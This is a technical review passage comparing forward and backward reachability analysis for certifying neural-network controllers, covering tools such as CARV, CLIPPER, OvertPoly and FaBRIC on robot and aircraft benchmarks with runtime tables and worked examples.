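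The network may not be the main source of looseness in this benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues repeated the test with networks of 32, 64 and 128 neurons per layer, and the volumes agreed to three digits before and after refinement. The equations of motion multiply the rotation rates by the sum of the squares of three orientation variables. Each variable ranges from $-7$ to $7$ in the operating domain, so the sum ranges from 0 to 147. Bounds on such a product are likely to be very loose over the whole domain and much tighter over a small box.

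### Smooth activations and splits inside the network

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) combines shrinking and splitting for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose coefficients directly bound their range. For each piece of the input region, the tool computes bounds forward through the network, then works back from the target, discarding values that can't lead into it. It alternates these passes several times. If the result is still unclear, it splits either an input variable or the range of a neuron inside the network, whichever should tighten the bounds more.

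The paper proves that, as long as the curvature stays bounded, the gap between the bounds on one such activation is at most a constant times the square of the interval's width. Halving an interval therefore reduces the gap to about a quarter. For a ReLU with its kink in the middle of the interval, halving the interval only halves the gap.

If the gap in the one-variable model is $c\,r^2$ instead of $\kappa r$, refinement becomes very effective in small regions, but its success again depends on the first region. With $|a| = 0.8$, $c = 0.05$ and a target one unit wide, any first region narrower than about 14.6 leads to widths that settle at about 1.37 or less, close to the true 1.25. If the first region is wider than that, the first round returns an even wider one, so refinement can't shrink it. In this model, refinement with smooth activations still needs reasonable control limits, a reasonable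 domain or some initial cutting.

Albool and Shoukry also report closed-loop results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The controller has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They linearised the simulator along recorded runs and merged up to 20 time steps into a single network with 40 hidden layers, so the tool treats all the steps jointly. The target was a forward pitch of at least 1 radian, which occurred when the robot fell. The tool searched for earlier states that lead to such a fall and for states that certainly don't.

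The 200 runs of the analysis covered every combination of five recorded falls, 20 horizons and two sizes of starting region. In checks on 20,000 random states per region, every state that led to the target lay inside the computed outer set. Even with 17 state variables, 99.6% of the splits cut the region of states rather than a neuron's range.

The guarantees apply to the linearised model but not to the simulator, where the robot's contacts with the ground can change the motion. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of choosing a first region, because each analysis began with a box around a recorded state from the right number of steps before the fall, with widths based on plausible sensor errors. This is enough to classify the states near a known trajectory, but not to find dangerous states elsewhere, which a backward tool would have to do to certify an arbitrary initial set.

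## Whether a better forward method would remove the advantage

Refinement removed much of the excess in early backward tools, so a fair comparison should also use a stronger forward tool. The main result in favour of backward analysis is the split-route test, in which the ground robots pass the obstacle on both sides. Reach-LP failed this test because it enclosed all the robots' positions after each step in a single convex set. Rober and colleagues accept that other forward tools might tighten the set's outer edges, but they knew of none that could deal with the space between the two routes.

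The argument that a cut through the initial square must follow the network's dividing line exactly is only partly right. The cut doesn't have to be exact over a fixed horizon, and if the tool stores boxes, even an exact cut may not be enough.

### The true forward set has no gap

A ReLU network is continuous, so each step of the closed loop is a continuous map, which sends connected sets to connected sets. Robots that start in one square therefore occupy a single connected set of positions at every step. After eight steps this set extends both above and below the obstacle, so part of it must join the two sides. That part can't pass through the obstacle, because the backward tool proved that no robot from this square enters the obstacle within nine steps.

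Under the hand-written rule that the network imitates, a robot on the axis slows to a stop at $(-2, 0)$, so the two sides probably meet near there. A robot that starts at $(-5, 0)$ and stays on the axis is at $x = -2.97$ after four steps and $x = -2.07$ after nine. From anywhere on the axis to the left of the obstacle, one step takes a robot no further right than $x = -1.83$. The obstacle's left edge is at $x = -1$, so a network would have to get the speed wrong by at least 0.83 to drive such a robot into it. If the network follows the rule reasonably well, the true forward set is a horseshoe with the obstacle between its arms and the bend near $(-2, 0)$.

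A perfect cut can fail because of the bend. The upper half of the initial square includes the dividing line, and robots that start on that line are still to the left of the obstacle when robots that started higher pass over it. One example is the set of robots that start at $p_x = -5$ with heights between 0 and 0.5. If the network follows the rule except in a narrow band around the axis, the smallest box around these robots after nine steps runs from $-2.07$ to $1.47$ horizontally and from 0 to 5.39 vertically, so it covers the upper half of the obstacle. The smallest convex polygon around the same robots misses the obstacle, because its lower edge is about 1.6 units high where it passes the obstacle's left side.

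### A cell that straddles the dividing line

A thin enough cell can contain robots that go both ways without causing a false alarm. To see how thin it must be, suppose that an even slope replaces the rule's jump at the axis across a band 0.1 wide, as in the contraction example. Suppose also that the robots start at $p_x = -5$ with heights from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and that the tool finds the smallest possible box for each cell at every step.

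Three cells are then enough for a nine-step proof. The middle cell contains heights from $-0.000005$ to $0.000005$, and the other two contain everything above and below it.

| Step | Middle cell, horizontal | Middle cell, vertical | Upper cell, horizontal | Upper cell, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about $-2.64$ | $-0.54$ to $0.54$ | $-2.64$ to $-2.07$ | $0.54$ to $3.38$ |
| 6 | $-2.40$ to $-2.37$ | $-1.07$ to $1.07$ | $-2.37$ to $-1.34$ | $1.07$ to $4.00$ |
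| 9 | $-2.07$ to $-1.08$ | $-2.93$ to $2.93$ | $-1.08$ to $1.47$ | $2.93$ to $5.39$ |

The middle box is still to the left of the obstacle after nine steps. The upper box is to the left of it for the first five steps and above it from the sixth step on. The lower box mirrors the upper one. A full square of starting positions needs more cells, because robots that start further right pass the obstacle sooner. A real tool also needs more cells, because its network bounds are loose and its boxes accumulate error from step to step.

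The middle cell has to be so thin because the slope stretches heights near the axis about tenfold per step, so only robots that start extremely close to the axis are still in front of the obstacle at the end. A uniform grid with rows this thin would need 100,000 rows, while a tool that kept halving the cell next to the axis would need about 16 cuts on each side. If the band were 1 wide instead of 0.1, each step would only double the heights, and the middle cell could be much thicker.

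Each extra step in the horizon needs a middle cell roughly ten times thinner. No finite set of starting cells works for every horizon, because a robot exactly on the dividing line never passes the obstacle, while its neighbours eventually do. Once they do, any convex set that contains both overlaps the obstacle. So a forward tool that cuts the initial set in the right places could match the nine-step backward proof, but it couldn't match the proof with no time limit that DRIP found for the same kind of robot.

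### Forward tools that produce tighter boxes

Much of the recent work on forward analysis deals with a different problem, the growth of excess over long horizons. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertPoly, a tool for nonlinear physics. OvertPoly lays a grid over the states and encloses each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear surfaces built on the grid points. It then combines these surfaces with an exact encoding of the ReLU network in a mixed-integer program, which can include several time steps.

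On a unicycle model of a car, OvertPoly covered 50 steps in five blocks of ten joint steps. It took 3,941 s, compared with 16,348 s for OVERTVerify, an earlier tool of the same type, but its final set had about 1.6 times the volume. On a six-variable aircraft model, OVERTVerify took more than three hours when it treated three steps jointly, while OvertPoly took less than three hours with 20, but at 20 joint steps OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger.

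Another approach is to tighten a box only when it overlaps an obstacle. CARV, the version in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024), computes boxes one step at a time until this happens. It then recomputes the overlapping box from an earlier one, up to a chosen number of steps back, treating the steps between them jointly. If the overlap remains, CARV starts again from the initial set and works forward in long joint steps.

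Rober and How tested CARV on a ground robot with nonlinear physics that has to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps. CARV needed no joint calculation until step 35 and certified safety in 9.3 s. The alternatives show what long horizons cost a forward tool:

| Forward method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARV | 9.3 s | Safe |
| Joint steps on a fixed schedule, every ten steps | 9.7 s | False alarm |
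| Initial set cut into 648 equal cells | 540 s | Safe, using all 32 GB of memory |
| All steps joint | Stopped at 390 s | Out of memory after 40 sets |

The 648 cells come from dividing the two position variables into six intervals each and the heading into 18. With one box per cell per step, the tool computed 33,696 boxes. Rober and How found this grid by trial and error, and the same approach quickly becomes impractical with more variables. In *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober (2025) reports that CARV certified a six-variable nonlinear quadrotor in 32 s, whereas partitioning produced no proof.

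These tools would still fail the split-route test if they kept one box per step, because the smallest box around the true set already overlaps the obstacle. CARV's tightening couldn't remove that overlap. Rober and How measured the limit that boxes impose by enlarging both obstacles. CARV could certify radii up to 0.29 larger than the original ones, and the method with 648 cells could certify radii up to 0.11 larger. When the radii increase by about 0.33, even the best possible boxes fail. Rober's thesis proposal still plans to use backward analysis for problems with non-convex constraints, which suggests that CARV hasn't replaced it for obstacles of this kind.

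### Cutting the set after the robots have spread out

A forward tool can also cut the set at a later step. In the example above, the middle cell is 0.00001 high at the start but grows to about 0.14 by the fourth step. A tool that waited until then and repeatedly halved the set towards the axis would need about six cuts on each side instead of 16. Waiting is safe here because no robot has reached the obstacle by that step.

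CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, can make such cuts. When it cuts a set at a later step, it restarts the calculation from each cell and checks each cell separately against the unsafe set, so no box has to cover cells from both routes. CLIPPER picks each cut by estimating how much it would tighten the bound, so the user doesn't need to know where the dividing line is.

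The published gain from later cuts is modest. With 96 cells in each case, allowing later cuts instead of cutting only the initial set made the final set 1.4 times smaller for a unicycle model and 1.7 times smaller for an aircraft model, but took 15% to 25% longer. These benchmarks measure general tightness, and the benefit could be quite different for a system that stretches a thin layer of states around an obstacle.

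None of these forward papers repeats the split-route test, so there is no measured time to compare with the backward tool's 2.0 s. The closest experiment is CLIPPER's Navigation benchmark, in which a robot starts near $(3, 3)$ and has to reach a square around the origin. An obstacle covers positions from 1 to 2 in both directions, directly between the start and the goal. Akinwande and colleagues don't say whether all the trajectories pass it on the same side.

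CLIPPER certified the robot for 30 steps in 865 s. CORA, an established forward tool that can store non-convex sets, took 265 s. With a second controller, trained to withstand small disturbances of its input, CLIPPER took 106 s and CORA took 7.4 s, possibly because this training makes a network's output change more gradually, which would also widen the band in the split-route example. A third forward tool, immrax, failed with both controllers even though it divided the starting positions into a 15 by 15 grid.

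Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's lead here to the shape of its sets. CLIPPER stores boxes, which fit more loosely when a robot turns, so it needs more cuts to compensate.

CORA's record also shows that one failed run may be weak evidence about a method. In the comparison with OvertPoly, CORA crashed on the unicycle car. In the later comparison with CLIPPER, a discrete-time version of CORA certified the same car in 13.3 s and was the fastest tool tested. We understand Reach-LP's failure on the ground robot better than that crash, because we can trace it to the convex set, but it is still a result about one tool.

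### Exact sets in both directions

Exact forward and backward sets always lead to the same verdict, so a tool that could compute the true, horseshoe-shaped forward set would certify the split-route test too. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) computes exact forward sets for neural loops with linear models. Backward analysis therefore has no advantage in principle on this robot, though it may require less computation.

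The exact backward method of Zhang and colleagues shows where that cost goes. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight segments, one flat and one sloping, and a binary variable can record which segment applies. Combining these descriptions layer by layer gives the exact set of all pairs $(x, u)$ in which $u$ is the network's command at state $x$. To go one step back, the method adds the condition

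$$A x + B u \in \text{target}$$

and keeps the states $x$ that satisfy it. The resulting set becomes the next target. No step encloses anything in a box, so the method adds no relaxation error or wrapping.

The same description of the network works in the forward direction. A tool can require $x$ to lie in the current set and collect the values of $Ax + Bu$, instead of requiring the next state to lie in a target. In either direction, the description gets longer at every step. Each backward step adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations per neuron, plus a small fixed number of variables and equations for the operating domain and the physics.

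This is a large improvement on the group's earlier forward method, whose set description grew exponentially with the number of neurons. But each additional binary variable can still double the number of convex pieces in the set, and the solver has to search through the combinations to check for an overlap.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons. They encoded the control limits of $-1$ and $1$ as two more neurons. After five backward steps, the set had 85 binary variables, 352 continuous ones and 265 equations. Constructing all five sets took only 0.045 s because it mainly involves stacking matrices. Checking them against the initial set took another 0.64 s.

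The exact sets proved that the system was safe, while BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP raised false alarms on the same problem after 1.23 s and 11.7 s, respectively. This is direct evidence that the excess in backward boxes can prevent a safety proof. The early backward tools are the weak baseline here, the reverse of the robot test. Zhang and colleagues didn't include HyBReach-LP or DRIP.

A second test used a robot with four state variables (two positions and two velocities) and a network of the same size. The five sets took 0.012 s to construct and 0.75 s to check, and the last set had 95 binary variables. By the same count, nine backward steps for the 20-neuron network of the split-route test would need 180 binary variables. The time for that check is hard to predict because it depends heavily on how many combinations the solver can rule out early.

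The final check treats the two directions almost symmetrically. A solver determines whether any trajectory starts in the initial set, follows the loop's dynamics at every step and ends in the unsafe set. An exact forward calculation would lead to the same problem. When a single program includes every step and both the initial and unsafe sets, "forward" and "backward" differ only in the order in which the constraints are written.

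The method is exact only within the chosen operating domain. For nonlinear physics, Zhang and colleagues suggest piecewise-linear bounds, which would bring back some overestimation. If the integer programs become too slow, a user can replace the binary variables with continuous ones. This turns the checks into linear programs but expands each backward set to a convex one. On the split-route robot, the expansion might add little error because the true backward sets stay near the obstacle, whereas a forward set treated the same way would also cover the space inside the horseshoe.

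### Rounding the state before it reaches the network

In 2022, Bak and Tran made the backward step tractable by changing the controller instead of the way sets are described. They analysed ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose neural networks choose from a short list of turning advisories. Their method, quantised-state backreachability, rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same command, so the tool can evaluate the network once per cell and doesn't need to bound its output.

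With a fixed command $u$ and linear physics, a state $x$ in a cell leads into the target exactly when $Ax + Bu + c \in \text{target}$. If the target is a polytope, the set of such states is too, and the tool can compute it exactly. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and five give ten billion, although a backward search only has to visit the cells that can lead into the unsafe set.

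Rober and colleagues object that the rounding alters the network and can change its behavior, and that the method doesn't handle continuous outputs. The first objection matters for any safety proof because the guarantee covers the controller with rounding. An operator relying on that guarantee has to install the rounding step in the aircraft too.

Rounding would make the forward problem easier too. A rounded controller's output can jump from one cell to the next, so the forward set no longer has to be connected. On the ground robot, a grid line along the axis could separate the robots that go up from those that go down, with none left on a dividing line. The places to cut would be known in advance, and each piece would keep its shape until it crossed another grid line. A forward tool could then follow both routes exactly, but it would have to track more pieces each time a box landed across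 several cells.

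## What the two directions cost and prove on the same benchmarks

A tool can combine the two directions by going forward from the initial set for some of the steps, going backward from the unsafe set for the rest, and checking whether the two results overlap at the step where they meet. FaBRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, does this for systems with nonlinear dynamics, using OvertPoly for the forward steps and DRiPy for the backward steps. They timed it against OvertPoly alone on the same networks. This is the most direct recent comparison of the two directions.

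### How the two halves join

Split the horizon into $T = F + B$ steps. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe set $O$, FaBRIC computes forward boxes up to step $F$ and backward boxes for up to $B$ steps before a collision. It then checks two conditions:

$$\bar R_t \cap O = \emptyset \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, F \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar R_F \cap \left(\bar P_0 \cup \bar P_{-1} \cup \dots \cup \bar P_{-B}\right) = \emptyset$$

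The first condition rules out a collision during the first $F$ steps. If a collision happened at a later step $s$, the state at step $F$ would be in both $\bar R_F$ and the backward box for $s-F$ steps, which the second condition rules out.

Meeting partway can also, in principle, limit the growth of excess. Growth factors multiply along each run, but the widths of the two boxes only add where the runs meet. In the example of the square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, let the initial and unsafe sets both be squares of width $w$. After eight turns the forward box is $16w$ wide, so a forward tool can rule out a collision at that moment only if the centres of the two sets are more than $8.5w$ apart along one axis. With four turns in each direction, both boxes are $4w$ wide and the required distance falls to $4w$. With six turns forward and two backward it is $5w$, so even a short backward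 run gives most of the benefit in this example.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, FaBRIC needs an inner set, which is an under-approximation of the states that are in the goal $B$ steps later. The proof succeeds if the whole forward box at step $F$ lies inside this set.

Disturbances widen the difference between the two kinds of proof. Suppose a robot on a line stands still except for a random push of up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. It may be in the region from 0 to 1 after one step if it starts anywhere between $-0.1$ and $1.1$, but it is certain to be there only if it starts between $0.1$ and $0.9$. A proof that the robot avoids an obstacle in that region has to use the wider interval, and a proof that it reaches a goal there has to use the narrower one.

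*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) first outlined the strategy, called FaBRe, with the same division of the horizon but no experimental results. It defined only the narrower kind of set and used it for both properties. For an obstacle, that definition leaves out states from which only some disturbances cause a collision. The boxes would probably have been valid anyway, because its optimisation problem treats the disturbance as a free variable and so covers those states too. The March version defines both kinds of set.

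Wang and colleagues had already combined the two directions in 2025, in work that Akinwande and colleagues describe as refining the domain for systems with linear physics. The general idea is that a trajectory heading for a collision must lie in both the forward set and the backward set at every step, so the network can be bounded over just their overlap, which is much smaller. FaBRIC instead starts its backward half from the whole operating domain and compares the backward boxes with a forward box only at step $F$.

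The forward half provides a partial check on that domain, since a user can see whether the box at step $F$ lies inside it.

### Runtimes

The benchmarks are TORA, the unicycle and the aircraft's attitude, the same three as in the DRiPy comparison. For each, Akinwande and colleagues trained three ReLU networks to imitate a conventional controller that plans ahead. The hidden layers have 50, 100 or 200 neurons for TORA, 250, 500 or 1,000 for the unicycle, and 32, 64 or 128 for the aircraft. FaBRIC split TORA's 20 steps into 15 forward and 5 backward, the unicycle's 50 into 47 and 3, and the aircraft's 10 into 8 and 2.

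All times are in seconds. The last column adds FaBRIC's two runs.

| Benchmark and network | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FaBRIC, reaching the goal | Both FaBRIC runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 1.99 | 6.41 | 10.87 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.21 | 6.61 | 10.09 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.29 | 8.92 | 16.70 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 292 | 281 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 260 | 261 | 521 |
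| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 409 | 385 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 4,001 | 8,365 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 | 14,841 |

For avoidance alone, FaBRIC was about three times slower than forward analysis on TORA, four to seven times faster on the unicycle and 1.7 times faster on the aircraft. But one forward run checks both avoidance and reaching the goal, because the tool can compare the same boxes with the obstacle and the goal. FaBRIC needs a separate backward calculation for each property. With both calculations counted, it was still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, but it took about twice as long as forward analysis on the aircraft and about eight times as long on TORA.

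The sum somewhat overstates the time FaBRIC needs, because both proofs use forward boxes from the same initial set, and a tool could compute those boxes once and reuse them. Doing so wouldn't change the result for the aircraft, where the goal-reaching run alone took longer than forward analysis.

### Why a backward step usually costs more

Akinwande and colleagues expected backward steps to take more computation than forward steps, so they assigned at least three quarters of every horizon to forward steps. They reasoned that the backward problem contains the forward one. A backward program has the same network and physics as a forward program, but it also requires the next state to lie in the target and does not confine the current state to a small box.

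The missing box matters because these tools need a binary variable for a neuron only if its input can take either sign over the region in question. In a 30-step forward run with the original unicycle controller, Akinwande and colleagues found that OvertPoly needed binary variables for only 5 of the 500 neurons. Many more neurons probably need them over the whole operating domain, and DRiPy has to solve the problem again in every round of refinement.

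The TORA results allow a rough estimate of the time per step in each direction. In a separate test, DRiPy's five backward steps took 5.17 s for the small network. If they took about as long inside FaBRIC, the 15 forward steps accounted for the other 1.24 s of FaBRIC's 6.41 s total. A backward step would then have taken about 1 s and a forward step about 0.08 s, a ratio of 12. For the large network, the ratio is 9. On the linear ground robot, where neither tool used integer variables, the backward tools took only four to five times as long as Reach-LP.

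The aircraft doesn't fit this pattern. With the small network, DRiPy's five backward steps took 1,166 s, or 233 s each, while the ten forward steps took 698 s each. The gap was wider with the large network, at 125 s per backward step and 722 s per forward step. The forward steps may have been slower because the tool treated more of them jointly, and a forward program over a long block of steps can be harder to solve than a backward program over a short one.

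Joint treatment quickly becomes slow in the backward direction too. For the small unicycle network, DRiPy took 1,898 s to go back five steps. FaBRIC's avoidance run for that network, with 47 forward steps and 3 backward, took 292 s in all. Going back two more steps therefore made the backward calculation take at least six times as long. Had FaBRIC used five backward steps on this network, it would have been slower than forward analysis alone. For the medium network, the same five steps took only 125 s because refinement needed far fewer rounds. The best split between forward and backward steps can evidently differ between networks trained for the same task, and FaBRIC doesn't yet have a way to choose it.

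### Where the time went on the unicycle

FaBRIC's best result was a 78% time saving on the small network. This is hard to explain by the backward steps alone, because they replaced only 3 of the 50 forward steps, or 6% of the horizon.

The division into blocks may explain this. FaBRIC's forward half covers the unicycle's 47 steps in four joint blocks of ten and one of seven. Akinwande and colleagues' earlier experiments with OvertPoly covered all 50 steps in five blocks of ten, and the runtimes for networks of the same three sizes were within 1% of the forward-only times in the table. If the forward-only runs also used five blocks of ten, their first four blocks were the same as FaBRIC's. Those four took less than 281 s for the small network, so the fifth would have taken more than 1,000 s. For the large network, the fifth would have taken more than 2,500 of the 2,928 s.

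On this reading, FaBRIC was fast because it never had to solve the last ten-step block. A forward tool could also avoid that block by splitting it into blocks of seven and three steps, though the final box would be somewhat looser. Akinwande and colleagues report no such run, so we can't tell from the published times how much of the speedup came from working backward and how much from using a shorter block.

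The choice of network and forward tool can also matter more than the direction. OvertPoly took 562 s on TORA with the original benchmark controller but about 2 s with a newly trained network of the same size. CLIPPER took 0.7 s on the original TORA controller and 79 s on the original unicycle controller, where OvertPoly took 3,941 s. CLIPPER runs on a graphics processor, so these times reflect hardware as well as algorithms. Its gain over OvertPoly on the unicycle is about 50-fold, while FaBRIC's largest is less than eightfold. Three of FaBRIC's four authors wrote the CLIPPER paper, in which Akinwande and colleagues cite FaBRIC but leave it out of the comparison.

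FaBRIC could use CLIPPER for its forward half. The forward steps would then be so fast that replacing a few of them with backward steps might save no time.

### What a goal-reaching proof adds

The bounds that produce an over-approximation, or outer set, can't directly produce an inner set, because they also include states that only *might* reach the goal. The backward part of FaBRIC's goal-reaching proof therefore relies on forward analysis. FaBRIC proposes a box inside the outer set, runs forward analysis from it, and accepts the box if the result lies entirely within the target.

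Akinwande and colleagues tried three ways of proposing the box, which they had sketched in simpler form in the FaBRe outline. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each state variable, and needs a forward check for every size it tries. CRISP needs fewer forward checks because it first simulates points spread evenly over the outer set, then looks for a large box inside the convex hull of the points that reach the target. That hull may also contain states that miss the target, and the forward check rejects a box that includes any of them. To handle such cases, CLEAN looks for a large box that contains none of the failed points, but it needs binary variables to exclude each one. When a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the check, the search starts again inside it, up to ten times.

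FaBRIC used CRISP, the best of the three overall. For the small aircraft network, CRISP took 5,297 s to find a five-step inner set, compared with 18,041 s for SHARP and 13,828 s for CLEAN. DRiPy took less than a quarter of CRISP's time to find the five-step outer set of the obstacle. In the FaBRIC runs for that network, the goal-reaching proof also took longer than the avoidance proof, by 4,364 s.

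On the unicycle, though, the two proofs took almost the same time, and the goal-reaching run was slightly faster for two of the three networks. CRISP computed a five-step inner set with the small network in only 137 s. Forward checks take much less time on the unicycle than on the aircraft, so repeating them adds less to the runtime.

Inner sets also have error, since they leave out states that reach the goal. TORA's goal box has a volume of 0.16, while the five-step inner set that CRISP found for the small network has a volume of 0.00038, about 420 times smaller. The true set might also be smaller than the goal, so we can't tell how much of this reduction is error. The whole forward box at step 15 has to fit inside the inner set, which has less than four times the volume of the initial set, so any excess in the forward box makes it harder to fit.

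The earlier tool *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes inner sets with mixed-integer programs and uses them to check whether a system reaches its goal. In a reimplementation by Akinwande and colleagues, BURNS found a set 1.7 times as large as CRISP's for the small TORA network, but took 33 s compared with CRISP's 8.5 s. On the unicycle, it returned no set with positive volume. It also failed on the aircraft, where it had to find a few suitable points in a six-dimensional domain and ran out of memory beyond 50 million samples. CRISP avoids most of that search by sampling only from the outer set.

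### Runtimes without verdicts

Akinwande and colleagues give the time for each FaBRIC run but not its verdict, so a listed time may come from a run that ended in a false alarm. The unicycle's goal-reaching runs give a reason for caution. In the OvertPoly experiments, whose runtimes almost match the forward-only times, the final forward boxes had volumes between 36 and 54, while FaBRIC's goal for the unicycle is a box with a volume of 1. If the networks are the same, the forward box at step 50 can't lie inside the goal. Forward analysis could still have proved the property at an earlier step, because the system only has to reach the goal once.

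FaBRIC also had a demanding target, since its forward box at step 47 had to fit inside a three-step inner set. The largest five-step inner sets for the three unicycle networks had volumes between 0.016 and 0.034, and the three-step sets may not be much larger. It would be useful to know whether the box fitted.

The table doesn't measure excess either. It gives no volume for the forward box at step $F$ or for the backward boxes it must not intersect, and no distance between them. DRiPy's separately reported volumes compare only backward methods, so they can't show whether the forward or the backward boxes contained more excess at the meeting point.

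Backward analysis also covered only a small part of each horizon (25% on TORA, 20% on the aircraft and 6% on the unicycle) and never more than five steps. No run went backward all the way to the initial set, so the comparison doesn't measure how backward excess accumulates over a long horizon with nonlinear physics. Akinwande and colleagues also don't identify any benchmark where trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides, the situation in which backward analysis succeeded most clearly.

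A more informative test would keep the network and obstacle fixed and move the meeting point step by step from the end of the horizon to the beginning. If each run used joint blocks of the same length and reported its verdict and the gap between the boxes, the results would show whether the backward steps saved time, reduced excess or did both.
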